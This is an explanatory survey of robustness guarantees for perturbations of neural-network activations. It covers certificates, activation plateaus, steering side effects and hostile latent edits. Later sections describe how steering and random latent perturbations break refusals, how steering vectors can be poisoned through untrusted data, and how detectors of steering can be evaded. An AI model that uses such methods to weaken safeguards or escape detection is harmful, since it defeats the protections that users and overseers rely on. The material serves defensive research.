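# Robustness guarantees for perturbations of a neural network's internal activations

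## What it means to perturb activations, and what a guarantee says

A neural network turns its input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights that stay fixed after training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers an inner layer produces for a particular input are called its activations, and they change with the input.

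Research on robustness usually studies whether a network's output stays the same when someone alters the input, such as a few pixels of a photograph or a few words of a prompt. Researchers can also keep the input fixed and ask how far the network's internal activations can change before the output changes. A robustness guarantee for activations is a proof that no change to them up to a stated size will alter the output.

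Much of the recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token from the first layer to the last. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running sum for a token is called its residual stream. If someone adds another vector at layer 10, it enters the sum in the same way as layer 10's own update, and every later layer receives the changed sum as input.

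### Splitting the model in two

Splitting a network at a layer gives a front part h and a back part g, so that the whole model is f(x) = g(h(x)), where x is the input and h(x) is the vector of activations at the split. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* that practically every deep learning architecture can be split this way, and that the split is not unique. The network's robustness can differ from one split to another.

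The split makes it easy to write two kinds of disturbance side by side:

- input perturbation: f(x + δ) = g(h(x + δ))
- latent perturbation: g(h(x) + δ)

An input perturbation δ has the shape of an input and passes through the whole network, while a latent perturbation δ has the shape of an activation vector and passes only through the layers after the point where it is added. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write a training objective for each, and the formulas differ only in where δ is added. Adding a small vector to activations always makes sense because they are numbers, but a word can't be perturbed this way, and Sun and colleagues stress that language has no natural distance between sentences.

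In this literature, "latent" can also refer to an image generator's latent space, the set of short codes from which it builds pictures. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, move along directions in that space to change the weather in a street scene or the hairstyle in a portrait, and then certify that a separate classifier gives the same answer for all the altered pictures. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) is closer to the present subject because it bounds how far a network's inner features can turn away from their original direction. However, both results concern changes to the network's input, so neither covers a δ added to h(x).

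### Who can write to activations

Latent perturbations have four main sources. In activation steering, someone adds a chosen vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour, such as making it more or less willing to refuse a request. An attacker with access to the model's internals can make the same kind of edit for a hostile purpose. A hardware fault can change an activation by flipping a bit. In latent adversarial training, an optimizer searches for the most damaging δ within a limit, and the model learns to behave well despite it.

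The adversary in that training need not represent a real attacker. Casper and colleagues perturb activations in the hope that the model will also withstand failures nobody foresaw, such as new jailbreaks or hidden triggers planted in its training data. They say they are not defending against someone with access to the latent space.

An ordinary chatbot user sends and receives text but cannot write to activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, call this black-box access and contrast it with the white-box access of a developer, or of anyone who has downloaded an open-weights model. Even companies that host models have needed extra software to access activations. The standard package of vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, supports neither reading nor modifying important internal states, according to *vLLM Hook v1*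 (2026), which describes a plug-in that adds these functions. *Undercurrent* (2026) reports that the usual extension points expose only the final scores for the next token.

The obstacle is an engineering problem, and people are solving it. *VERS* (2026) steers models inside vLLM with a small hook that edits the full residual stream at chosen tokens without changing the weights. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, surveyed 20 published methods that read or write activations and built a serving system that lets an operator turn such edits on or off for each request.

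More people may also have access to a model's activations when it runs on more than one machine. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes a set-up in which a local device computes the first few layers and sends the activations over an untrusted network to a server. The paper focuses on the risk that an eavesdropper could reconstruct the user's text, but someone able to alter the traffic could presumably perturb the activations as well. *SENTINEL* (2026) deals with such tampering in decentralized training, where participants hold different layers and a malicious one can sabotage the activations passed between them.

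### Certificates and tests

Fix an input x and a cut. Choose a perturbation budget ε, which is the largest size of δ allowed, and a property of the output worth protecting, such as the class that an image classifier picks. A certificate is a proof of the following statement:

for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, g(h(x) + δ) gives the same answer as g(h(x)).

The symbol ‖δ‖ denotes a norm, which measures the size of a vector. The certified radius at x is the largest ε for which the proof holds there. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) gives a guarantee of this form for a version of the back part of an image classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the activations.

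A toy case shows how a guarantee "for all" perturbations differs from random testing. Let the activation vector have two entries, and let g answer A if the first is larger and B if the second is. Suppose h(x) = (3, 1), so the answer is A. The nearest point where the answer changes is (2, 2), at a distance of √2, or about 1.41, so the answer can be certified for a budget of 1.4 but not for 1.5. Suppose a tester tries perturbations of length 1.5 in random directions. Raising the first entry doesn't change the answer, and neither does raising both equally. Only about one direction in nine flips it. The tester will soon find one of these with two entries, but with several thousand, random directions almost never point close enough to the direction that changes the answer, and the tester could go on for years without finding a failure.

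The tester measures empirical robustness, meaning how well the model withstands the particular perturbations that somebody tried. Serious testers follow the gradient of the model's error to find a bad δ rather than relying on chance. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that stronger attacks provide stronger empirical evidence, but that evidence still covers only the attacks tried. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recall that many defences against input attacks looked sound until someone improved the search. One successful perturbation proves that the model is not robust at that budget, but however many perturbations fail, an untried one could still succeed. A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the true radius, and a certificate gives a lower bound. The two bounds meet at 1.41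 in the toy case, but in a real network the gap between them may be wide, and a failed proof does not by itself show that a damaging perturbation exists.

How robust a model is and how easily its robustness can be proved are also separate questions, as Brau and colleagues point out for inputs. A heavily trained model may be very hard to fool yet offer no way to prove it, while a simple linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have tiny radii. They also warn that a certificate shows only that the model's answer stays the same within the budget, even if that answer is wrong. The same is true for activations.

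Some guarantees may not hold for every data point. The theorem of Sun and colleagues concerns perturbations of the hidden representation, but it bounds a probability over typical data, so unusual points may be exceptions. Such a bound can be useful for comparing models, but it is much less useful against an attacker who can choose the point.

### What a guarantee has to specify

A claim that a model is "robust to activation perturbations up to 5" is nearly meaningless unless it specifies the layer, the token positions, the norm and the property guaranteed to hold, because changing any of these can completely change the result.

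In the system of Blum and colleagues, every application must specify the layers where it acts and one of eight positions within each layer. One of their examples checks the activations at layer 12 and, if they match a given pattern, adds a "refusal" vector at layers 15 to 23. A certificate for a single δ at layer 15 does not cover that edit, because the edit adds another δ at each layer from 16 to 23.

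It also matters which token positions are perturbed. Mishra and colleagues use a definition of steering in which the same vector is added at every token, including those the model has just generated, so each new activation depends on earlier ones that have already been perturbed. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which verifies classifiers that screen text for harmful content, uses only the activations at one final token. If the activations at 100 tokens each move by a distance of 1, the combined perturbation has a length of √100, or 10, compared with 1 for a single token.

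The usual norm is Euclidean length, but many methods bound each entry separately instead. In the toy case, the tipping point at (2, 2) is a Euclidean distance of 1.41 away, but a change of 1 in each entry reaches it. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, a vector that moves every entry by ε has a Euclidean length of 64ε, so a bound of ε describes a very different region under each norm. The region also doesn't have to be centred on a single h(x). *Beyond Red-Teaming* draws boxes around clusters of activations that harmful texts produce and checks whether the classifier labels any point in a box as safe.

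The protected property is the hardest part of a guarantee to define for a language model. For an image classifier, the property is clear enough: the predicted class stays the same. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is that the most likely next token stays the same, but a proof of that covers only one step of a reply that may run to hundreds of tokens. Users care about something looser, for example that the model still declines to help with a crime, however it words the refusal, and nobody can determine that from the scores for a single token.

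### Absolute and relative size

Two models with the same certified radius at an inner layer are not necessarily equally robust, because the radius depends on the scale of the activations. If we multiply the output of h by 100 in any network and have g begin by dividing by 100, the model f still gives the same output for every input, but every latent radius grows a hundredfold.

Trained models naturally differ in activation scale by amounts of this order. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how well four models, each with about three billion parameters, withstand an attacker who subtracts a vector from the residual stream. For this comparison, they measured the typical length of each model's activations at the layer they steered.

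| Model | Median length of the activations | A perturbation of length 10, as a share of that |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 13 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 127 | 7.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B-SFT | 228 | 4.4% |
| Mancelle-3B | 7,459 | 0.13% |

The largest figure is more than 500 times the smallest. A perturbation that would nearly overwhelm SmolLM3's activations would be negligible in Mancelle. Castillo and colleagues therefore set the strength of their attack as a multiple of the typical activation length, up to twice that length, and compared the models on that scale. Using relative size, ‖δ‖/‖h(x)‖, also rules out the rescaling trick, because the factor of 100 cancels.

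Measuring a perturbation δ relative to the length of the activation vector can still be misleading. If a few neurons have much larger activations than the rest, they largely determine that length, so a 5% change overall could be enormous for a neuron whose activations are usually small. One can instead normalize each neuron separately, for example by dividing each entry of δ by the amount that neuron ordinarily varies. Casper and colleagues tried a normalized distance for this reason and found no clear difference in their training results. This is some evidence that the choice matters little in training, but it may still matter in a certificate, where the norm determines which perturbations the proof covers. In the same experiments, they also clipped every perturbed activation to the range seen in the current batch of data, to keep the optimizer out of irrelevant parts of the space.

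### Reachable activations

That clipping is used because a budget around h(x) may consist mostly of activations that are not reachable, meaning that no real input produces them. For example, a common step in neural networks replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent perturbation at a cut just after that step can easily produce negative activations that no input could.

A counting argument shows that prompts can reach almost none of a language model's activation space. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though vast. Each prompt produces only one point in the continuous space of activations at a given layer and token position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts produce different points with probability one over the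 model's random initial weights. They assume smooth components, and they note that an engineer could make two prompts produce the same point deliberately or by quantization, which stores numbers at coarse precision.

Mishra and colleagues extended the argument to steering. Developers usually compute a steering vector from the model's own activations, as the difference between two averages, so it might conceivably carry one reachable point onto another even though the space is mostly empty. The researchers proved that it almost surely does not. They also tested three small models with an algorithm that tries each token in the vocabulary until one reproduces a given activation. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and model. When the researchers instead chose the token that came closest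 at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which the model answered as it would without steering.

How much this matters depends on where the perturbation comes from. Steering and hardware faults can put the model directly at points no prompt can reach, so a guarantee against them has to cover such points in full. A failure found only at those points may pose no danger from someone who can only type prompts, though the relation between latent and input guarantees is more complicated than this suggests. The theorem also rules out only exact matches. A prompt whose activations came very close to a steered state might well produce much the same behaviour, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come.

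## How trained language models respond when their activations are moved

An experimenter can write activations that no prompt produces into a model, run the remaining layers and see how the output changes.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the residual stream vectors A and B after the first layer at the last token of two prompts. They ran the first prompt with A replaced by each of 50 points on the straight line from A to B, given by A + t(B − A) with t running from 0 to 1. For each point, they measured how far the vector after the last layer moved from its value in the unmodified run.

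Janiak and colleagues moved a model's activation in steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another and measured how much the output changed. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely changed at first, switched abruptly partway along, and then barely changed again. They call the flat stretches stable regions. Other researchers call the flatness around an activation an activation plateau. For prompts with similar meanings, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one ending in "a cloud of dust", the output changed roughly in proportion to how far the activation had moved, and the researchers infer that both prompts lie in the same region.

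They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The switch was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. Models therefore acquire plateaus in training. The plateaus are also large, since hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates changed sign on the way across a single boundary. Among the other model families they examined, Gemma was an exception, though later work with a different measurement found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

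### Why the output switches

The usual explanation starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features (concepts it can use) than its activations have dimensions. The directions for different features then have to overlap a little, so each active feature adds a weak signal along the others. To compute with such features, the model needs to suppress weak signals and pass on strong ones. It would therefore also suppress a small perturbation and pass on a large one.

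*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour geometrically. The researchers moved activations around circles centred on the origin, which keeps their length constant, and measured how fast the output changed at each angle. The layers squeeze together points near a natural activation, forming what the researchers call a basin. In a zone between two natural activations, the layers pull points apart, so a small step there produces a large change in the output. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to the feedforward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately.

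Artificial activations behave differently from natural ones, even when they have the same mean and covariance. Two artificial activations generally share one basin, with no barrier between them. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, barrier height alone separated natural pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) likewise found flatter plateaus around real activations than around random points. So even if the response is flat around h(x), it may not be flat around an activation that an earlier perturbation has already displaced.

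The response also depends on the direction of the perturbation. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed real activations in steps of length 0.5. On average, the output changed fastest at a distance of about 21 when they pushed towards another real activation, and about 26 when they pushed towards a random point. A typical activation has length 56. Such comparisons depend on how the experimenter draws the random directions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposed a better random baseline, and one effect that had looked abnormally large no longer did when compared with it.

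### Feature-specific error correction

If models correct errors in order to protect features, they should respond more to a push along one feature than to an equal push along a blend of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. Adding a vector to an activation usually changes its length as well as its direction, so they rotated the activation a towards a chosen direction d instead:

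a(θ) = cos(θ) · a + sin(θ) · ‖a‖ · d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖

Here θ is the angle of rotation and d⊥ is the component of d perpendicular to a. The vector a(θ) has the same length at every angle. A rotation by θ moves the activation a distance of 2 sin(θ/2) · ‖a‖, so a 30° rotation moves it by about half its length.

The main experiment rotated the activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, at the last token, and measured how far the residual stream moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short passages of web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this response passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the largest response that the weaker direction could produce alone. A single threshold for all directions was tried first, but sensitivities varied too much. By one measure, the most responsive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as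 the least.

They then rotated activations towards various mixtures of the two directions and recorded where each mixture broke the plateau. After each axis was scaled by the breaking point of its direction, the results fit a curve of the form |u|ᵖ + |v|ᵖ = 1. If p = 2, the curve is a circle and a mixture breaks the plateau at the same scaled distance as either direction alone, but if p is above 2, the curve bulges towards a square and mixtures break the plateau at a greater distance.

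| Direction | How the researchers obtained it | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Difference in average activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Directions from a separate network trained to rebuild activations from a few parts | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | An optimizer's search for directions that most change later activations | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
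| Random difference | The contrastive recipe applied to randomly paired texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Principal components | Directions in which natural activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | Uniform draw from all directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The random-difference row is the strictest control, because its directions have the statistics of real activations and lack only a shared concept. Its values stay close to 2, which suggests that the shared concept is what moves the other directions' values away from 2. The evidence is weakest for MELBO, whose interval barely excludes 2.

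The effect is modest. When two directions break the plateau at the same angle, the formula implies that an even mixture of them has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far to break it, measured by the sine of the angle. That is about 5% further at p = 2.3, compared with 41% if each direction had a fully independent threshold.

The result held when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layer, the threshold, the token position and how they measured the response, and when they added vectors instead of rotating. It also appeared in five other models. Across all these variations, the mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. As they turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

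The true exponent p may be higher, because contrastive directions probably match the model's features only roughly. In a small artificial network whose features the researchers knew exactly, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions were moderately misaligned. The researchers acknowledge that plateaus might instead reflect a learned robustness unrelated to error correction, or a mechanism that returns stray activations to the region where natural ones lie. A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature, because when they searched for directions that maximize p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

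The effect of steering also depends on both the size and the direction of the added vector. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a steering vector scaled to match the natural change between two tasks had almost no effect. The much larger conventional vector changed the answer in both models tested. In Llama, equally large vectors in other directions did not change the answer.

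### Why a gradient can mispredict a larger step

Running the model for every perturbation takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effects from a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes for a tiny step. Multiplying the gradient by the perturbation δ predicts the effect of the full step, but this prediction can be far too low on a plateau, where small steps barely change the output.

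A response could follow the curve R(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 1))), where s is the size of the step. It stays near 0 until s approaches 1, then rises steeply to almost 1. The slope at s = 0 predicts that a step of 1.5 will change R by 0.0007, but the actual change is 0.99. Including the curvature at s = 0 raises the prediction only to 0.006, because neither the slope nor the curvature there reflects the steep rise near s = 1.

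For a score M that depends smoothly on the activation, the general formula is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where ∇M is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Doubling δ doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so a gradient that works for small steps can fail for larger ones.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. They tested 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to nine billion parameters. For the five most influential components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. The gradient estimate understated the effect of one attention head in GPT-2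 by a factor of 4.4.

Adding the curvature term usually reduced the error, in one Gemma-2-2B task from 7.4% to 0.6%. But in one Pythia-410M task it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the step was too large for any estimate based only on the starting point. Splitting the step into five and recalculating at each stage brought the error down to 18%. Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature comes mostly from the layers after the perturbation, and that they could learn almost nothing about it by inspecting the perturbed component alone.

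Most of the error in gradient estimates can be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that four components account for 80% of the error in GPT-2. Estimates that are accurate in one model can also be wrong in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares gradient estimates with real effects in models that control robots. The two agreed closely in one model, with a correlation of 0.946, but in another the largest positive estimate was for a kind of perturbation whose real effect was negative.

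Ordinary steering strengths are often too large for gradients to predict the model's response accurately. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, calculates how far one can push activations along a direction before the second- and third-order terms exceed half the first-order effect. At a steering strength of 1, a common default, the response was no longer proportional to the push on 92% of inputs in the median test. The calculated limit correlated with the measured one in all eight models, but the calculation does not account for terms beyond the third order.

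Curvature also varies by direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the Hessian of a behavioural score with respect to a steering vector in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. The 15 sharpest directions accounted for 1–5% of a typical steering vector's squared length but had a disproportionate effect on generated text. In one Llama test, they accounted for 2.6%, and removing that component shrank the gap between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities by a factor of three to four.

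### Fort's scaling law

An attacker would let an optimizer choose the direction. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, perturbed the activations of the first few tokens of a text, just after the step that turns tokens into vectors. The optimizer's goal was to make the model continue with an exact string of randomly chosen tokens. Fort recorded the longest string for which half the attacks succeeded, and found that it grew in proportion to the number of tokens attacked:

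longest controlled output = κ × number of attacked tokens

The proposed explanation counts bits. One token's activation vector has d entries of p bits each, so it gives the attacker dp bits to set. Choosing one output token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂ V bits. If the attacker needs χ input bits to fix each output bit, then

κ = dp / (χ log₂ V)

With d = 512, p = 16, V = 50,000 and χ = 20, the attacker controls 8,192 bits, and determining each output token takes about 20 × 15.6 = 312 bits. This gives κ ≈ 26, so perturbing one token's activations could determine about 26 output tokens. Fort measured 24 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and these dimensions.

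Fort calculated χ from the measured κ, so the test of the theory is whether χ stays the same across models. In the Pythia family it ranged from 15 to 25, which is fairly steady given that the largest model had 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. The theory fits Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 less well. They have the same number of parameters and the same activation dimension, but κ was 43 for one and 78 for the other, so κ must depend on something besides dimension.

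Fort also attacked the 70-million-parameter model by replacing input tokens. Forcing a single output token took about eight replacements, so this attack was roughly 200 times weaker per token than the attack on activations. Most of the difference disappears when the input is measured in bits, because a token carries only about 16 bits. Token replacement needed 8.3 input bits per output bit, and the activation attack needed 21.7. The comparison is rough, since Fort used a greedy search for tokens and gradients for activations, but it suggests that access to activations is powerful largely because it lets the attacker set many more numbers.

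Fort did not bound the size of the perturbation, and lists size-limited attacks as future work. The law therefore describes how much an attacker can control if they can change activations by any amount. It gives no certified radius, and it is consistent with the existence of plateaus because a successful attack may have moved the activations far outside them.

### Random noise and the worst direction

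Random noise can badly underestimate the effect of the worst perturbation when curvature is uneven. Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions and the response to a perturbation δ is ½ δᵀHδ, with a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 1 in all the others. A perturbation in the sharp direction has 1,000 times the effect of one of the same length in any other. A random perturbation spreads its squared length almost evenly over all 4,096 directions, so its average curvature is (1,000 + 4,095) / 4,096, or about 1.24. Without the sharp direction the average would be 1, so a tester using random noise would hardly notice the difference. The tester would need perturbations about 28 times as long to get the same average response as an attacker who knew the sharp direction. Randomized smoothing derives certificates from noise, but they apply to a model that averages its answers over that noise.

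Plateau measurements have a similar limitation, even when the directions are natural or optimized. Each one covers only a line, an arc or a flat slice of a space with thousands of dimensions. Many results are also medians, so the output may have switched much earlier for some prompts. For a given input, a plateau-breaking angle gives only an upper bound on the certified radius, as any successful attack does. If the response crosses the threshold at 30°, no certificate that it stays below the threshold can cover a budget larger than 0.52 ‖a‖.

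Certifying a plateau would require a proven limit, not just an estimated one, on how fast the output can change at every point within the budget. Zhang and Wang give a formula that bounds the error left after their curvature correction. The bound holds if one knows how quickly the Hessian can change along the path. They estimated that rate from three points on each path, and in GPT-2 the actual error exceeded the resulting bound in 18% of cases.

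## Steering and hostile changes to activations

Activation steering at one layer replaces the original activation a with

a + αv

where v is the steering vector and the number α sets its strength. This is a latent perturbation with δ = αv.

To compute v, a developer typically runs the model on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that don't, then subtracts the second group's average activation from the first's. Suppose activations have two entries, and formal texts average (2, 5) while informal ones average (1, 1). Then v = (1, 4), and steering with α = 0.5 moves an activation of (3, 1) to (3.5, 3). The vector v includes every average difference between the two groups, including unintended ones. If the first entry tracks length and the second formality, steering will make replies more formal but also a little longer, because the formal examples happened to be longer.

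Someone steering a model wants a large effect on one behaviour and almost none on anything else. In most robustness work any change in the answer counts as a failure, but steering also fails if nothing changes.

### When steering works

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, producing 1.4 million replies. A separate model labelled each reply as understeered if the concept was missing, oversteered if the reply no longer answered the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise.

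As α increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Across all the strengths tested, 11–23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and on how the researchers computed v. Choosing the best α for each concept would raise this rate, but that value is hard to know in advance. For some concepts, steering went from having no effect to making the output incoherent within a narrow range of strengths, while other concepts had a wide usable range. Steering toward surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, succeeded about half as often as steering toward conversational habits, such as asking a clarifying question.

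Activations at the first few tokens of a reply help predict how the full reply will turn out. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to compare steered and unsteered activations at those tokens and predict which of the three labels the full reply would get. On concepts absent from its training data, its F1 score was about 0.7 out of a maximum of 1. An operator could use it to abandon a bad steering strength early, but it is wrong too often to support a guarantee.

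### What else steering changes

The most detailed study of side effects is *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, by Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026). They defined 67 behaviours and tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each behaviour they could steer reliably, they generated replies to 96 prompts at five values of the steering strength α, all within the range where the text did not degenerate. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours, and they fitted a line to measure how each score changed with α.

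Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of α. Random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points, so the side effects depend on the directions used for steering. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. In this pattern, steering that made replies more elaborate also raised initiative and depth of explanation, and made the model less concise.

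Developers often check for side effects by measuring whether two steering vectors point in similar directions. The best such measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that a symmetric measure can't capture side effects that depend on which of the two vectors is applied. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. Similarity to the refusal direction was no better as a warning, since it had no positive correlation with a vector's measured effect on refusals.

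Ong and colleagues did better by estimating, from unsteered text alone, how a steering vector changes as it passes through the layers. For 68–78% of the side effects they flagged, they correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. These predictions help an operator decide what to test, but they don't put an upper bound on the size of an effect.

Prompting is a useful baseline because it also changes behaviour without retraining. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models and combined eleven measures of damage to fluency, ability, safety and truthfulness into one score. No method that edits activations expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without doing more damage. The damage generally grew with α. It also tended to be worse outside English. On the smaller model, 11 of 13 methods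 lost more relevance on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than on English ones. An operator who measures side effects only in English could therefore underestimate them.

Steering can also weaken a model's refusals without much change in its scores on standard benchmarks. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that scores on two tests of knowledge typically changed by less than 5% under steering, while jailbreaks succeeded more often. Steering for purposes unrelated to safety can have this effect too. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), vectors computed from harmless data for purposes such as JSON formatting made models less likely to begin their replies with a refusal and easier to jailbreak.

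*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes COAST, a method that searches for the least disruptive change to activations that still produces a chosen amount of steering. It estimates disruption from how natural activations vary. A low estimate doesn't by itself limit how much any particular behaviour will change.

### Two guarantees that can conflict

An operator might want a limit on the side effects of permitted steering. For a given vector v, every strength α up to a maximum, and every input x in a stated set, this guarantee would require

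|s(h(x) + αv) − s(h(x))| ≤ τ

Here s scores some behaviour other than the target, such as how likely the model is to refuse a harmful request. We compute it by running the back part of the model from the given activation. The largest acceptable change in s is τ.

The operator might also want the model to resist unwanted steering, meaning that it still refuses for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. This is much harder to prove because it covers a ball of perturbations around h(x), while the limit on side effects covers only a line segment for each input.

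The guarantees conflict when a permitted vector lies inside the ball and is supposed to change the protected behaviour. A security firm might steer a model to refuse less often so that it will explain malware to the firm's analysts, and an attacker might add the same vector for another purpose. The back part g receives only the sum h(x) + δ, so it computes the same output in both cases, and a guarantee that stops the attacker also stops the firm. If the operator only wants to change the tone of replies, both guarantees can hold as long as the steering doesn't affect refusals. The results for harmless vectors show that operators can't assume it won't.

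A model might avoid the conflict if it could detect steering and respond accordingly. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained seven models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not been trained on, and none of the seven reported an injection when there was none.

But the trained models were easier to steer. On factual questions, vectors that pushed towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than in the original models. This was partly because strong steering often made the original models produce gibberish, which did not count as the wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent. In the one model tested on harmful requests, the training also raised compliance from 1% to 23% before any steering.

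Detection also depended on the steering vector's direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the detection rate fell below 10% for vectors that pointed far from those in the training data, even at the same length, so an attacker could presumably evade detection by choosing such a direction. Even a perfect detector could not establish who was authorized to steer. That information has to come from outside the activations, for example from access controls on the server.

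### Recovery while the steering continues

Some models recover from steering without being trained to. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain ordinary subjects, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They aimed for a steering strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and started again. It did this in 7.4% of 4,877 replies, and in 3.8% of all replies it did so and its final attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models stayed below 1%.

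Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart, so the steering causes them. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 internal features whose activity differed between replies that matched their prompts and replies that did not. Setting these features to zero cut the share of replies with multiple attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries. On 20 new prompts, removing the 26 features cut recoveries by 30–45%. However, about half of the 26 were more active on relevant text, so the group does not simply detect irrelevance.

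Off-topic text in the model's own reply is enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't have to detect the perturbation itself. When the unsteered model was given the beginning of an off-topic reply, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In comparable steered runs, it restarted in 2–3% of cases and about half of those restarts succeeded, so continued steering makes recovery harder.

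What happens after the restart is less clear. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance when the model began from nothing, 30.4 when it continued from a relevant passage, and 54.5 when it continued from its own correction. The correction may provide better context than the other passage, or another mechanism may be involved.

Adding an instruction to get back on track raised Llama's recovery rate to 14.8%. Even a much higher rate would not be a certificate, because the output has already changed by the time the model corrects itself. The tests also steered models towards irrelevant topics, so they don't show whether a model would recover from steering towards harmful answers. McKenzie and colleagues note that the same resistance could interfere with steering meant to make a model safer, since the model cannot distinguish helpful steering from hostile steering.

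### Hostile perturbations and refusals

*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can tamper with steering vectors through the untrusted data used to build them, and so may not need access to the running model.

Someone with direct access to a model's activations can break its refusals even with random perturbations. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on 100 harmful requests, perturbing each layer of every model in turn. Another model judged whether each reply was unsafe. The two models below almost always refused without perturbations.

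| Model | Direction of perturbation | Requests that failed at one or more layers | Requests that failed at the worst single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Random | 89% | 45% |
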